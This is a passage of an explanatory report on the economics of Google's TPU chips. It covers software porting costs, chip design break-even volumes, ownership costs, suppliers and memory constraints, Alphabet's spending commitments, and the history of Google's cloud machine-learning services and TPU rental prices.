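Patel and colleagues expect Anthropic to reach 40%. On TPU v4, Google's best settings ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's. If the gap between Anthropic and a novice were as wide, the novice would reach about 17% and would lose money by switching to the cheaper chip.

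The $10 million is a guess, and the cost for one model can be far lower. SemiAnalysis reports that tuning its 397-billion-weight test model took hundreds of engineering hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, 500 hours would cost $100,000, which a company spending $350,000 a year on computing could recover in about a year if it saved 30%. But the engineers came from Google and Inferact, a start-up that works on vLLM, and they started from Google's existing kernels. They tuned one model in one number format. A typical customer would also have to check that answers stayed correct, train its staff, and usually keep its GPU software working too.

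### Why the laboratories moved first, and what coding agents change

AI laboratories have the largest computing bills. At $1.60 an hour each, the 600,000 TPUs that Anthropic agreed to rent would cost about $8.4 billion a year, so a 1% saving would cover a $10 million software port about eight times. The laboratories run a few models of their own, rather than many models built by others, and can design them to suit the chip. Anthropic also had former Google compiler engineers who already knew the TPU's software.

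Meta is another very large buyer, but it didn't want to rewrite its code in JAX. According to Patel and colleagues, Google built TorchTPU mainly for Meta. A customer that large can make the seller pay for much of the work of porting its software. By 2026 TPUs were running in Meta's own data centers, according to *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own, could make switching chips worthwhile for smaller buyers. Porting suits agents because they can check their work by timing the ported model and comparing its outputs with the original's, which should be nearly the same. Much of the tuning also consists of trying block sizes and keeping the fastest. If agents cut the cost of the illustrative port from $10 million to $1 million, the yearly computing bill at which a 30% saving covers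 the port in one year falls from $33 million to about $3.3 million.

The effect will vary by chip. Agents learn from public code, and far more of it exists for CUDA than for any rival. Google keeps its compiler private, so agents lack the same details that human engineers do. Agents also help Nvidia's customers get more out of the GPUs they own, which reduces the saving from switching. An entrant that publishes its compiler and thorough documentation would have the most to gain.

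### The hardware lottery

Researchers face switching costs too, and these can influence which ideas succeed. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea may beat a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s, but deep networks took over only around 2012, after people had started running them on GPUs designed for video games. Hooker worried that specialized chips would strengthen this effect by making ideas that don't fit them more expensive to try.

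TPUs provide some evidence for her view. Patel and colleagues note that TPUs are slow at sorting and at reading from scattered addresses. Mixtures of experts need both, and they run well on TPUs today because Google's engineers put a great deal of effort into special kernels. SemiAnalysis's test model also contains a recurrent layer, a relative of the networks that Transformers displaced. Google first wrote it in plain JAX, then in a series of kernels, the last of which ran mixed batches 2.14 times as fast as the one before it. Google's engineers did that work for a popular model, but a graduate student with an equally promising layer would have had only the slow version and might have concluded that the idea was bad.

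A common argument is that software layers now keep machine-learning ideas from being tied to particular chips. In this arrangement, every framework translates its programs into a shared set of operations called StableHLO, and each chip maker writes one translator from StableHLO to its own instructions. OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* gives the goal as letting a large share of models run unmodified on new hardware. OpenXLA's members in 2023 included Nvidia, Google and the chip start-ups Cerebras and Graphcore, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenXLA Delivers Flexibility for ML Apps* (2023).

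These layers make unusual ideas much easier to run, but they do less for speed, and researchers judge ideas partly by how much they can train on a given budget. Simpson similarly says that with TorchTPU, a model should run after a one-word change but won't reach the TPU's peak speed, because its shapes may still suit a GPU. So the reply answers only part of Hooker's argument. A chip maker has an equivalent problem if its design is good at something the shared operations don't express. Compiled programs won't use that strength, and the maker will have to go back to writing kernels and persuading people to call them.

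### Ways around the problem

An entrant can support PyTorch well. The slot that Google used is open to anyone, so getting models to run takes fairly little work, but making them run fast takes much more. TorchTPU took Google about 15 months, as long as the first TPU took from design to service, even though Google began with a mature compiler, years of Pallas kernels and help from Meta. The work continues after release because new models keep appearing. vLLM and SGLang concentrate on Nvidia when a new model comes out and offer passable support for AMD, so an entrant has to supply its own engineers or pay others to do the work. Amazon opened a public test of its own PyTorch software, TorchNeuron, in the same month as Google's release, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Buyers may soon simply expect good PyTorch support.

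An entrant that serves a few very large buyers has to support only a few models, and the buyers' engineers can do part of the work. In return, it has to accept lower prices and depend on those buyers. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia computers before it had used a single TPU, because Nvidia offered it an investment to keep its business. An entrant could likewise spend a year adapting its chip for a laboratory, only for the laboratory to get better terms from Nvidia and stay there. If the laboratory does buy, it will want a say in the next design, which may then suit no other buyer.

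The entrant can also keep its chips and sell model output, as several start-ups have done. Customers send text and get text back without needing to know what hardware produced it. The chip maker ports each model once and spreads the cost over everyone who uses it. But it has to pay for the chips, data-center space and electricity before it earns anything, and it must have new open models running soon after release. Customers can also leave easily, because another provider can offer the same open model at a lower price per token.

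## Who pays for a chip: design cost, volume and supply

Whether a newcomer sells its chips or keeps them and sells model output, it has to pay for the design before it has a single chip. The more chips it makes, the less of that bill each one carries:

cost per chip = design cost ÷ number of chips + manufacturing cost

A large user of computing can always buy GPUs instead, so designing its own chip is worthwhile only above a certain volume:

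break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip

The saving on each chip is what the owner would have paid to do the same work on GPUs, minus the cost of making and running the chip. If a design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000, the company breaks even at 100,000 chips.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Gain or loss after design cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | −$900 million |
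| 50,000 | $20,000 | −$500 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | $5,000 | +$1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | +$9 billion |

The real threshold is higher because some designs fail and the company spends the money two to three years before the savings begin. If only one design in three is good enough to use, that one has to repay the cost of all three, which takes 300,000 chips. If investors want a return of 15% a year, $1 billion spent two and a half years early has to bring back about $1.42 billion, the saving from 142,000 chips.

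### A new design every year

Google introduced four TPU systems in 2026, and Nvidia now replaces its main GPU about once a year. A company that keeps a design in production for two years spreads the design cost over more chips, but its chip competes with a better GPU in the second year. Suppose a $1 billion design saves $10,000 per chip in its first year of production and only $5,000 in its second. The table gives the average yearly gain under each schedule.

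| Chips made per year | New design every year | New design every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | $0.25 billion |
| 200,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $9 billion | $7 billion |

The company does better with a new design every year than with the slower schedule only if its volume exceeds 200,000 chips a year. Large producers therefore have good reason to keep up a pace that would lose money for a small one.

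### What a design costs

The best-known estimates of chip design costs come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* breaks down the IBS figure for a fairly large 2-nanometer chip into about $314 million for software, $154 million for verification and $257 million for everything else. VBsemi, a component maker, lists $249 million for a 7-nanometer chip, $449 million at 5 nanometers and $581 million at 3. TSMC makes the eighth-generation TPUs on a 3-nanometer process, so $581 million is the closest published figure for designing one of them. If each chip saved $10,000, it would take about 58,000 chips to recover that cost.

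These figures are probably too high for many companies. IBS estimated in 2018 that a 5-nanometer chip would cost $542.2 million to design, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* objects that only two or three such chips would be in production if this were true. VBsemi's later figure for the same process is 17% lower. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* points out that the $725 million estimate also assumes a company that starts with no design blocks. Start-ups often find cheaper ways to design a chip, and they can license finished blocks, such as memory controllers, from specialist firms.

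For an AI accelerator, however, the software estimate may be too low, because the maker has to keep writing kernels and improving the compiler as new models appear. Software is therefore a yearly expense as well as a design cost. Google has not published what a TPU generation costs to design.

### Where the saving comes from

The processor itself is cheap to manufacture. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* gives the example of a 3-nanometer iPhone chip that costs about $34 when a wafer yields 586 of them, which implies a wafer price of about $20,000. About 65 AI processors of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest size a foundry can print, would fit on that wafer. Each would cost about $310, or about $620 per working chip if half had defects.

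A finished TPU costs far more. Patel and colleagues valued an order for 400,000 Ironwood chips in complete racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Memory, packaging, boards, cooling and networking account for part of the difference, and the suppliers' profits for much of the rest. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia charges about four times its cost, and it earns a margin on the GPUs, processors, switches and cables in its servers. Broadcom also takes a high margin, but only on the TPU's silicon. A company with its own chip therefore saves mainly by not paying Nvidia's profit.

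Nvidia can shrink that saving by cutting its prices. Suppose a GPU costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and another company can have its own equally good chip made for $20,000, including its engineering partner's profit. That company saves $20,000 per chip and recovers a $1 billion design cost after 50,000 chips. If Nvidia lowered its price to $25,000, it would still have a 60% gross margin, but the saving would fall to $5,000 and the break-even volume would rise to 200,000 chips.

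Patel and colleagues think Nvidia would rather invest in the big AI laboratories than cut prices, because lower margins would alarm its shareholders. A laboratory still gains from such an offer, as OpenAI did, but a start-up designing a rival chip gets nothing and loses a possible customer.

### What captive demand changes

Google knew from a 2013 projection roughly how much computing its own services would need, so it could order the first TPUs for that demand and spread the design cost over a volume it knew in advance. A start-up has to order wafers and memory before customers have tested its chip, so it may end up with too few chips or too many. Google still relies on its own demand. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google was keeping most of its TPUs when Alphabet's executives described the new hardware business in July 2026.

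Internal users will also accept a chip that outside buyers would reject. Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, had two stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's H100 had five. Patel and colleagues call Trillium painful for novices but unbeatable on cost for engineers who could divide a model across it well. Google had many such engineers. It could also run its chips below their physical limits to make them more reliable, because it did not need to advertise the highest peak speed. The drawback was that the TPU teams long gave little thought to what outsiders needed.

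Google also pays no seller's margin on its own chips. Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an hour on an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, while outside customers paid up to 30% less. They also estimated that Anthropic paid $1.60 an hour. If that price reflects the full 30% saving, an hour costs about $2.29 on the GB200 and costs Google about $1.28 on Ironwood, leaving Google a margin of about 32 cents. By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had put Google's cost at $1.03, which would raise the margin to 57 cents at the same price.

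At those margins, the 600,000 chips that Anthropic agreed to rent would bring Google between $1.7 billion and $3 billion a year. That would pay for about three to five designs at $581 million each, so outside customers may now be covering the full cost of designing chips that Google first justified by its own use.

Utilization matters as much as price, because a chip costs its owner nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. At $1.28 an hour, a chip that works 90% of the time costs $1.42 per useful hour. A chip that works half the time costs $2.56 per useful hour, more than a fully used GB200. Google can give idle chips other jobs, such as training or processing documents overnight. A newcomer with one product, whose users mostly sleep at the same time, has less work to give its idle chips.

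### How many TPUs there are

Google does not publish how many TPUs it has made. The best public estimate is of their computing capacity rather than their number. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google's TPUs have the computing capacity of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Including its GPUs, Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity.

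Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so an Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s and the older, cheaper TPU v5e as about a fifth of one. Four million H100-equivalents could therefore be 1.7 million Ironwoods or 20 million v5e chips. Google's fleet is a mixture, so the number of chips must lie somewhere in between.

Comparing chips by peak speed also leaves out differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training. The estimate excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though both make far fewer than Google. These gaps could change Google's share by a few points, but it would still be one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

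About three-quarters of Google's AI computing capacity comes from chips it designed, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

At Google's scale, design adds little to the cost of each chip. A design cost of $581 million spread over a million chips adds $581 to each, about 2% of the $25,000 that a finished Ironwood costs. Over 10,000 chips, it adds $58,100 to each.

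### What a TPU costs to own

Total cost of ownership is a machine's purchase price plus the cost of powering, cooling, connecting and operating it over its life. Comparisons of this cost for TPUs and GPUs can differ widely because some use list prices, some use analysts' estimates and some come from Google.

List prices are the least useful, because large customers don't pay them, which was one objection to the earlier test of Trillium.

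Analysts estimate costs from prices of parts, power and contracts. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates what a chip costs the company that designs and runs it from what a customer pays, which includes the seller's margin. The advantage of Ironwood depends on which cost the comparison uses:

| Comparison | At Google's own cost | At an outside customer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour against GB200 (November 2025) | 44% lower | up to 30% lower |
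| Tokens per dollar against B200 (September 2026) | 76.7% more | 50.4% more |
| Tokens per dollar against B300 (September 2026) | 130.2% more | 96.0% more |

The September results imply that a customer who buys Ironwood pays about 17% more per hour than Google does, or about $1.21. The results also reflect Ironwood's most favorable case. With that many users on each chip, the first word of an answer took an average of 5.41 seconds to arrive, compared with 3.75 seconds on the B200 and 2.40 on the B300. When SemiAnalysis compared systems that completed a typical response in 20 seconds, Ironwood's cost was only 8% below the B200's. At about 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

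Newer tests use the long, many-step conversations typical of AI agents. Shan and colleagues ran the open language model GLM-5.2 in 8-bit numbers at speeds of 60 to 300 tokens a second per user. Ironwood produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were cheaper when they ran the model in 4-bit numbers, but the answers got worse. On Kimi K3, whose developers released it in a 4-bit format, Ironwood was about level with Nvidia's GB300 rack systems. A customer's choice of chip therefore depends partly on how much accuracy it will give up.

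Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told an investor conference in September 2026 that Google's AI servers as a whole earn back their cost in less than two years, and that its own chips take half as long as GPUs (quoted in Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud CEO*). Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, concluded that TPU servers earn back their cost in under a year.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Kurian compared TPUs with GPUs, not with Google's overall average. If three-quarters of Google's spending on AI servers goes to TPUs, and all the servers together pay back in two years, the TPUs take 1.75 years and the GPUs 3.5. At that split, the whole fleet would have to pay back in less than about 14 months for the TPUs to do so within a year. Kurian may have such a figure in mind, but he didn't give it.

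How quickly a chip pays for itself also depends on what Google charges. When computing is scarce, customers pay more, so the payback time shortens even though the chip is no better. Newcomers may have to sell in a less favorable market, so analysts' cost estimates are a better guide for them than Google's payback time.

The same estimates show how good a newcomer's chip has to be. The table assumes that the design costs $1 billion, and that each chip costs $1.28 an hour to own, which was Ironwood's cost to Google, and replaces a GB200 at $2.29 an hour for five years of constant use.

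| Work done, relative to a GB200 | Saving per chip over five years | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $34,000 | about 29,000 chips |
| 75% | $19,000 | about 52,000 |
| 65% | $9,000 | about 110,000 |
| 60% | $4,000 | about 240,000 |
| 56% | none | no volume is enough |

A good chip pays for itself at a volume that many large companies could reach. But a chip that does 60% of a GB200's work needs about eight times the volume of one that does 90%. These percentages refer to the performance the customer's software gets from the chip, so a poor compiler can raise the break-even volume as much as a poor design. The table is also too favorable to the newcomer, which would pay more than Google for parts and face cheaper GPUs before the five years were over.

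### Who makes a TPU

Google decides what a TPU does and designs most of it. Broadcom has done varying amounts of the later engineering, which turns a circuit description into the exact positions of transistors and wires. TSMC makes the chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix have supplied the high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* described this arrangement in 2023.

TSMC also does much of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a thin, finely wired slab of silicon. An ordinary circuit board can't carry enough connections between them. A company with finished processors and memory still has nothing to sell until it gets a place on the packaging line.

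Broadcom was Google's only TPU design partner from 2015 until December 2025, when MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, joined the program. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* reports that MediaTek is understood to handle TPU 8i, the inference chip, while Broadcom handles TPU 8t. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated that using two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30% compared with Broadcom alone. At $25,000 per chip, even a 10% cut would save $2.5 billion over a million chips, far more than the cost of a second design.

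Google can negotiate this way because each supplier wants a very large order. It still depends on Broadcom, whose role is secured until at least 2031, according to an April 2026 filing. The suppliers may keep some of the benefit. Liu reports that industry observers read Kurian's remarks as a sign that MediaTek and Broadcom could earn more from TPUs. A newcomer with a single order of 30,000 chips can hardly make partners compete for its business, and will probably pay whatever margin its partner asks.

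### Memory, packaging and Alphabet's commitments

Hart (2026) reports in *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs* that, according to a supply-chain director at Google Cloud, high-performance memory accounts for more than 75% of the cost of AI server hardware. Less than a year earlier, Patel and colleagues had called the chip the largest item in a TPU system's cost. Rising memory prices could explain the difference, but the two sources may also have counted the HBM inside the chip's package differently.

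If the director's figure is right, a newcomer that halved the cost of everything except memory would cut the price of its server by only 12.5%. Designs that use less memory would save more. Hart describes a Google method, TurboQuant, that compresses the KV cache sixfold without making the model worse.

Google also chose HBM3E, an older and cheaper type of memory, for its eighth-generation TPUs, while Nvidia and AMD moved to HBM4. As a result, TPU 8t has a memory bandwidth of 6,528 gigabytes a second, compared with about 22,000 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware presents this as a deliberate trade of speed for lower cost and fewer defects. A newcomer could make the same trade, but it would still compete with Google for HBM3E.

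Large buyers reserve packaging capacity years ahead. MediaTek first booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for Google's program, and its allocation could reach 150,000 by 2027, according to a report by the research firm TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware. Under the rough assumption that each wafer holds about 15 packages of this size, the first booking would cover 300,000 chips and the 2027 allocation more than 2 million.

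Alphabet's filings give some idea of what such reservations cost. Alphabet (2026) listed $707 billion of fixed or guaranteed commitments at the end of June under contracts with more than a year left to run. Most of this was for long-term supply agreements that secure production capacity for data-center equipment and parts through 2030. The total also included energy and content. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) gives a broader June total of $811 billion, which includes other contractual obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts purchase commitments at $924.4 billion by the end of September. That is a rise of at least 14% in three months, or 31% if the narrower June figure is the right comparison.

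At the peak of the first wave of AI chip start-ups, investors put about $3 billion a year into more than 100 companies. The June commitments alone are more than 200 times that annual amount.

Alphabet's capital spending has also risen in each of the past five quarters. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, sets out the figures:

| Quarter | Capital spending | Increase on a year earlier |
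|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $24.0 billion | 83% |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9 billion | 95% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.7 billion | 107% |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9 billion | 100% |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4 billion | 114% |

The last figure was 40% of Alphabet's revenue and 21% more than the cash its operations brought in. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in that quarter. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the nine months to the end of September. Alphabet did not explain the increase, though TPU systems awaiting sale would account for some of it.

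Promises on this scale are risky because Alphabet has to pay for the capacity it has reserved even if demand for AI falls. Some of its energy contracts also require it to pay for a minimum amount of power, even if it uses less. A newcomer without such obligations would lose far less in a downturn, and might then find memory and packaging easier to get.

### Does scale shut newcomers out?

Design cost alone doesn't stop a large buyer of computing from developing its own chip. On the estimates above, a good chip breaks even at tens of thousands of units, and Anthropic alone has agreed to take a million TPUs. Large buyers can also hire design help. Broadcom helped OpenAI with its first chip while working on Google's eighth generation, and MediaTek is offering Google the kind of help that it could sell to others. AI tools are also reducing the design work, as they did for OpenAI's Jalapeño. But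 for a start-up that expects to sell 5,000 chips, a $200 million design would add $40,000 to the cost of each one.

Supply is the harder problem. At the same assumed 15 packages per wafer, a newcomer that wanted 50,000 chips would need about 3,300 CoWoS wafers, or about 2% of MediaTek's possible allocation for 2027. TSMC could fit in an order that small without much trouble. But a supplier with more orders than capacity has little reason to favor a small customer that might be gone next year over one that will sign for several years and pay in advance. Most start-ups, unlike OpenAI, can't make commitments that suppliers will believe.

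Some newcomers can avoid waiting for HBM and the packaging that goes with it by designing a chip that keeps its numbers in memory on the processor. Such a chip holds far less, so a large model needs many more of them. Graphcore also did without HBM, and its chip fell far behind TPU v4, though perhaps not for that reason alone. A newcomer can also sell to a customer that has already reserved memory and packaging, and ask to use some of that supply.

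Even with its money and scale, Google faces bottlenecks. Patel and colleagues reported in late 2025 that its main constraint was electrical power, and that it often took up to three years to agree a contract with a new data-center supplier. Google got around this by promising to pay the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, if Fluidstack couldn't. Through Fluidstack, it could use sites that former cryptocurrency miners had already connected to the grid. A new chip maker can look for space with the same kinds of companies. But Nvidia has invested in many of the small cloud companies, which Patel and colleagues say gives them a reason to refuse rival chips.

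Delay may cost a newcomer more than high prices do. In the earlier example, a design saved $10,000 per chip in its first year and $5,000 once Nvidia had brought out a better GPU. A newcomer that waited a year for memory would save only $5,000 per chip from the start, so it would need 200,000 chips instead of 100,000 to recover its $1 billion.

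## Google's machine-learning cloud services and rented TPUs

A company with enough wafers and memory still has to find people to use its chips. Google could run its own services on them, and since 2018 it has also rented them out. Google Cloud's customers now use TPUs in three ways, in some cases without knowing it:

- With a ready-made model, the customer's program sends Google a picture, a recording or a question over the internet and gets back an answer. Programmers call the agreed format for such requests an application programming interface (API).
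- With managed tools, the customer brings data, and sometimes the design of a network. Google's software trains the model and then runs it, starting and stopping machines as needed.
- With a rented machine, the customer gets the chips themselves for a period and decides what runs on them.

The risk of owning hardware falls on different people in each case.

| | Ready-made model | Managed tools | Rented machine |
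|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays for | Requests or tokens | Training time or predictions | Chip-hours |
| Who pays for idle chips | Google | Google, between jobs | The customer, while it holds them |
| Who pays for slow software | Google | The customer, if the charge is by the hour | The customer |
| Who loses when a better chip comes out | Google | Google | Google on hourly rentals, the customer on long contracts |

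Google charges for some of its managed tools by time and for others by output. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* lists one kind of training at about $21.25 an hour and a forecasting method at $5 per 1,000 predictions. Customers therefore pay more when training runs slowly, but Google absorbs the extra cost when a forecast does.

### From the Prediction API to Gemini Enterprise

Google was selling machine learning five years before it had a TPU. It announced the Prediction API at its developer conference in May 2010, and KDnuggets' *Google Prediction API* (2010) described the service as a way to analyze historic data and predict likely outcomes. Developers uploaded past examples without choosing a learning method or hardware, and the service learned from those examples to make predictions about new cases, such as which film to recommend to a customer.

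Google opened the service to everyone a year later. Green reports in *Google Prediction API helps all apps to adapt and learn* that Ford researchers were using it to predict where a driver was heading, so that a plug-in hybrid could use fuel more efficiently. Google also planned a gallery where developers could sell access to models they had trained.

Google's next cloud services came out of its work on neural networks. On March 23, 2016, it announced Cloud Machine Learning, a managed tool for training networks written in TensorFlow. The tool was an alpha release, or early test version (Bilac, 2016, *Machine Learning in the Cloud, with TensorFlow*). The same day, Google added a speech-recognition API that covered more than 80 languages to its existing translation and image-recognition APIs (Ibarra, 2016, *Google takes Cloud Machine Learning service mainstream*). Redmond Channel Partner (2016)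 noted that Microsoft and Amazon already sold machine-learning services, so Google was catching up.

| Service | Kind | Start | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction API | Managed tool | Announced May 2010, open to all in May 2011 | Closed April 30, 2018 |
| Translation, vision and speech APIs | Ready-made models | All three on sale by March 2016 | Video, language and job-search APIs joined them by 2017 |
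| Cloud Machine Learning | Managed tool | March 2016 | Renamed, then replaced by Vertex AI |
| AutoML | Managed tool | January 2018 | Became part of Vertex AI |
| Cloud TPU | Rented machine | February 2018 | Still on offer, with newer chips |
| Vertex AI | Managed tools and models | 2021 | Renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, April 22, 2026 |

Google announced the end of the Prediction API without explanation and directed users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine, as the 2016 tool was by then called. Customers could do the same job on the newer tool with networks they designed themselves, so Google had little reason to keep both. AutoML suited customers who didn't want to design a network. They supplied labeled examples, such as photographs of their products, and Google's software searched for a network that could tell them apart.

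Vertex AI gathered these tools into one product in 2021, according to AI Tech Connect's *Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Google attributed the product's latest renaming to a change in what customers build. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) write that companies now run AI agents across several of their systems, often without security controls. The new platform gives each agent an identity and a record of its actions, and offers more than 200 models, including Anthropic's Claude. Google also merged Agentspace, a separate product for company agents, into Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026).

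These changes forced a company that had built on the Prediction API in 2011 to rebuild within seven years. Vertex AI's customers had an easier time because Google carried the old functions over. A newcomer that offers services will also have to choose between keeping old products running and annoying its few customers.

### Renting a TPU in 2018

Google Cloud said in late 2016 that it would begin offering GPUs in 2017, so customers could rent Nvidia's chips from Google before they could rent Google's own. Google first offered TPUs for rent on February 12, 2018, in a public beta. Each "Cloud TPU" was a board with four second-generation chips, 64 gigabytes of HBM and a peak speed of 180 trillion operations a second.

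InfoQ (2018) reported that customers had to request a TPU quota and explain what they wanted it for. TOP500, a website that ranks supercomputers, warned that they might have to queue. Before the beta, Google had given access only to selected partners and researchers.

A customer first rented an ordinary virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Programs on that machine sent work over the network to the TPU board. The board ran only TensorFlow programs, and not all of those. AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018) reported that some TensorFlow operations were missing, model parallelism was unsupported, and training recurrent networks was subject to limits. According to the announcement reprinted by insideHPC (2018), Google offered tested versions of a few popular models and left "adventurous" experts to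 adapt others themselves.

This was a good offer for customers whose models suited the TPU. Google said a customer could train ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in under a day for well under $200. At $6.50 an hour, a board cost $156 for 24 hours. InfoQ compared this with an Nvidia P100 GPU, which rented for $1.46 an hour and had a peak speed of about 21 trillion operations a second. Per unit of peak speed, the TPU cost about half as much.

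The research group AI Impacts calculated that renting one TPU board continuously for three years would cost about $171,000. It judged that the cheapest GPUs, and even the cheapest cloud computing, offered more arithmetic per dollar. TPUs therefore made more sense for customers already renting large Nvidia GPUs than for those who could buy cheap GPUs.

### What changed, and what a TPU costs now

Google later let customers log in to the host computer that feeds the TPUs. They no longer had to send data across the network from a separate machine, and they could find mistakes more easily because their programs ran next to the chips. In 2019 Google first opened larger machines, pods of its second- and third-generation TPUs, to outsiders, also in beta.

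An older price list, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, shows the terms after the first few years. The four-chip board had fallen to $4.50 an hour, or $1.35 if Google could take it back at any moment. The virtual machine added 95 cents for ten hours of use. Customers could rent slices of up to 2,048 cores, or 1,024 chips, but only with a trial quota or a contract of one or three years. Google billed those contracts every month, whether or not the customer used the chips.

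In May 2017, Google promised researchers free access to 1,000 TPU boards. Its later TensorFlow Research Cloud program let them use second- and third-generation TPUs free for a limited time.

The table below shows the hourly price of one chip from 2018 on. The 2025 prices come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*. The Ironwood prices come from *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*, a guide by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises Google's customers. The last two columns divide that price by the chip's peak 16-bit speed and by its memory bandwidth.

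| Chip and date of price | One hour, no contract | One hour, three-year contract | Per 1,000 trillion operations a second | Per 1,000 GB a second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2, February 2018 | $1.63 | – | $36 | $2.32 |
| v2, later list | $1.13 | – | $25 | $1.61 |
| v5e, 2025 | $1.20 | $0.54 | $6.10 | $1.46 |
| v5p, 2025 | $4.20 | $1.89 | $9.20 | $1.52 |
| Trillium, 2025 | $2.70 | $1.22 | $2.90 | $1.65 |
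| Ironwood, 2026 | $12.00 | $5.40 | $5.20 | $1.64 |

The price of arithmetic on rented TPUs fell about 12-fold between the first rentals and Trillium, while the price of memory bandwidth hardly fell after the early price cut. The four recent chips differ tenfold in hourly price, but all cost between $1.46 and $1.65 per unit of bandwidth. Google hasn't said how it sets these prices, and the Ironwood figure comes from a single source. Still, the pattern fits how memory limits language models in practice.

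The Next Platform's *Lots Of Questions On Google’s “Trillium” TPU v6, A Few Answers* forecast a bigger fall in the cost of arithmetic, about 24-fold from the second-generation TPU to Trillium. A factor of two in that figure comes from comparing Trillium's 8-bit speed with the older chip's 16-bit speed.

A three-year contract costs 45% of the hourly rate, so it saves money if the customer uses the chip more than 45% of the time. A one-year contract costs 70% of the hourly rate, so the chip must be in use more than 70% of the time. The customer also takes on the risk that a better chip appears during the contract. Someone on a three-year v5p contract pays about $4.10 per 1,000 trillion operations a second, while a customer renting Trillium by the hour pays $2.90. For work that depends on memory, the v5p contract is still much cheaper, at $0.68 per unit of bandwidth against $1.65.

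Anthropic pays an estimated $1.60 an hour for an Ironwood chip, less than a seventh of the price without a contract. Redress Compliance argues that buyers should worry less about discounts than about delivery, and should get the number of chips, the region and the date written into the contract. It sells help with such contracts, so it has an interest in saying this. Google does charge extra for fixed dates, however. An Ironwood chip costs $8.40 an hour for a customer who books them and $6.00 for one willing to wait in a queue.

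### Who rented TPUs before 2025

Apple is the best-documented outside user of TPUs. In July 2024 its engineers reported training the server model behind Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, on 8,192 TPU v4 chips, in eight slices of 1,024. They trained a smaller model for phones on 2,048 v5p chips. Midjourney, which generates images from text, also trained on TPUs. Anthropic became a Google Cloud customer in early 2023 and agreed later that year to run Claude on v5e chips.

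These companies had unusual engineers. Apple and Midjourney wrote their training programs in JAX, and Anthropic employed former Google engineers. Ordinary businesses were much slower to rent TPUs. Google Cloud now reports that Lightricks, a maker of video software, completed 40% more training steps a day after moving its code to JAX, and that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, ran its research programs two to four times as fast at 30% lower cost. Google chose these cases and doesn't say which chips the customers used before.

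Google Cloud's chief executive said it had a little over 100 "significant" TPU customers by October 2026, Haranas reported. That is a modest number for one of the world's largest cloud companies after more than eight years of renting out TPUs, though a few of these customers rent on an enormous scale.

Google Cloud was also smaller than its main rivals, with about 12% of the cloud market at the end of 2024, compared with 30% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Most companies therefore kept their data and programs with a provider that had no TPUs. To try TPUs, they would have had to move data to Google's cloud as well as change their software.

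### Unsuitable chips, or too few of them

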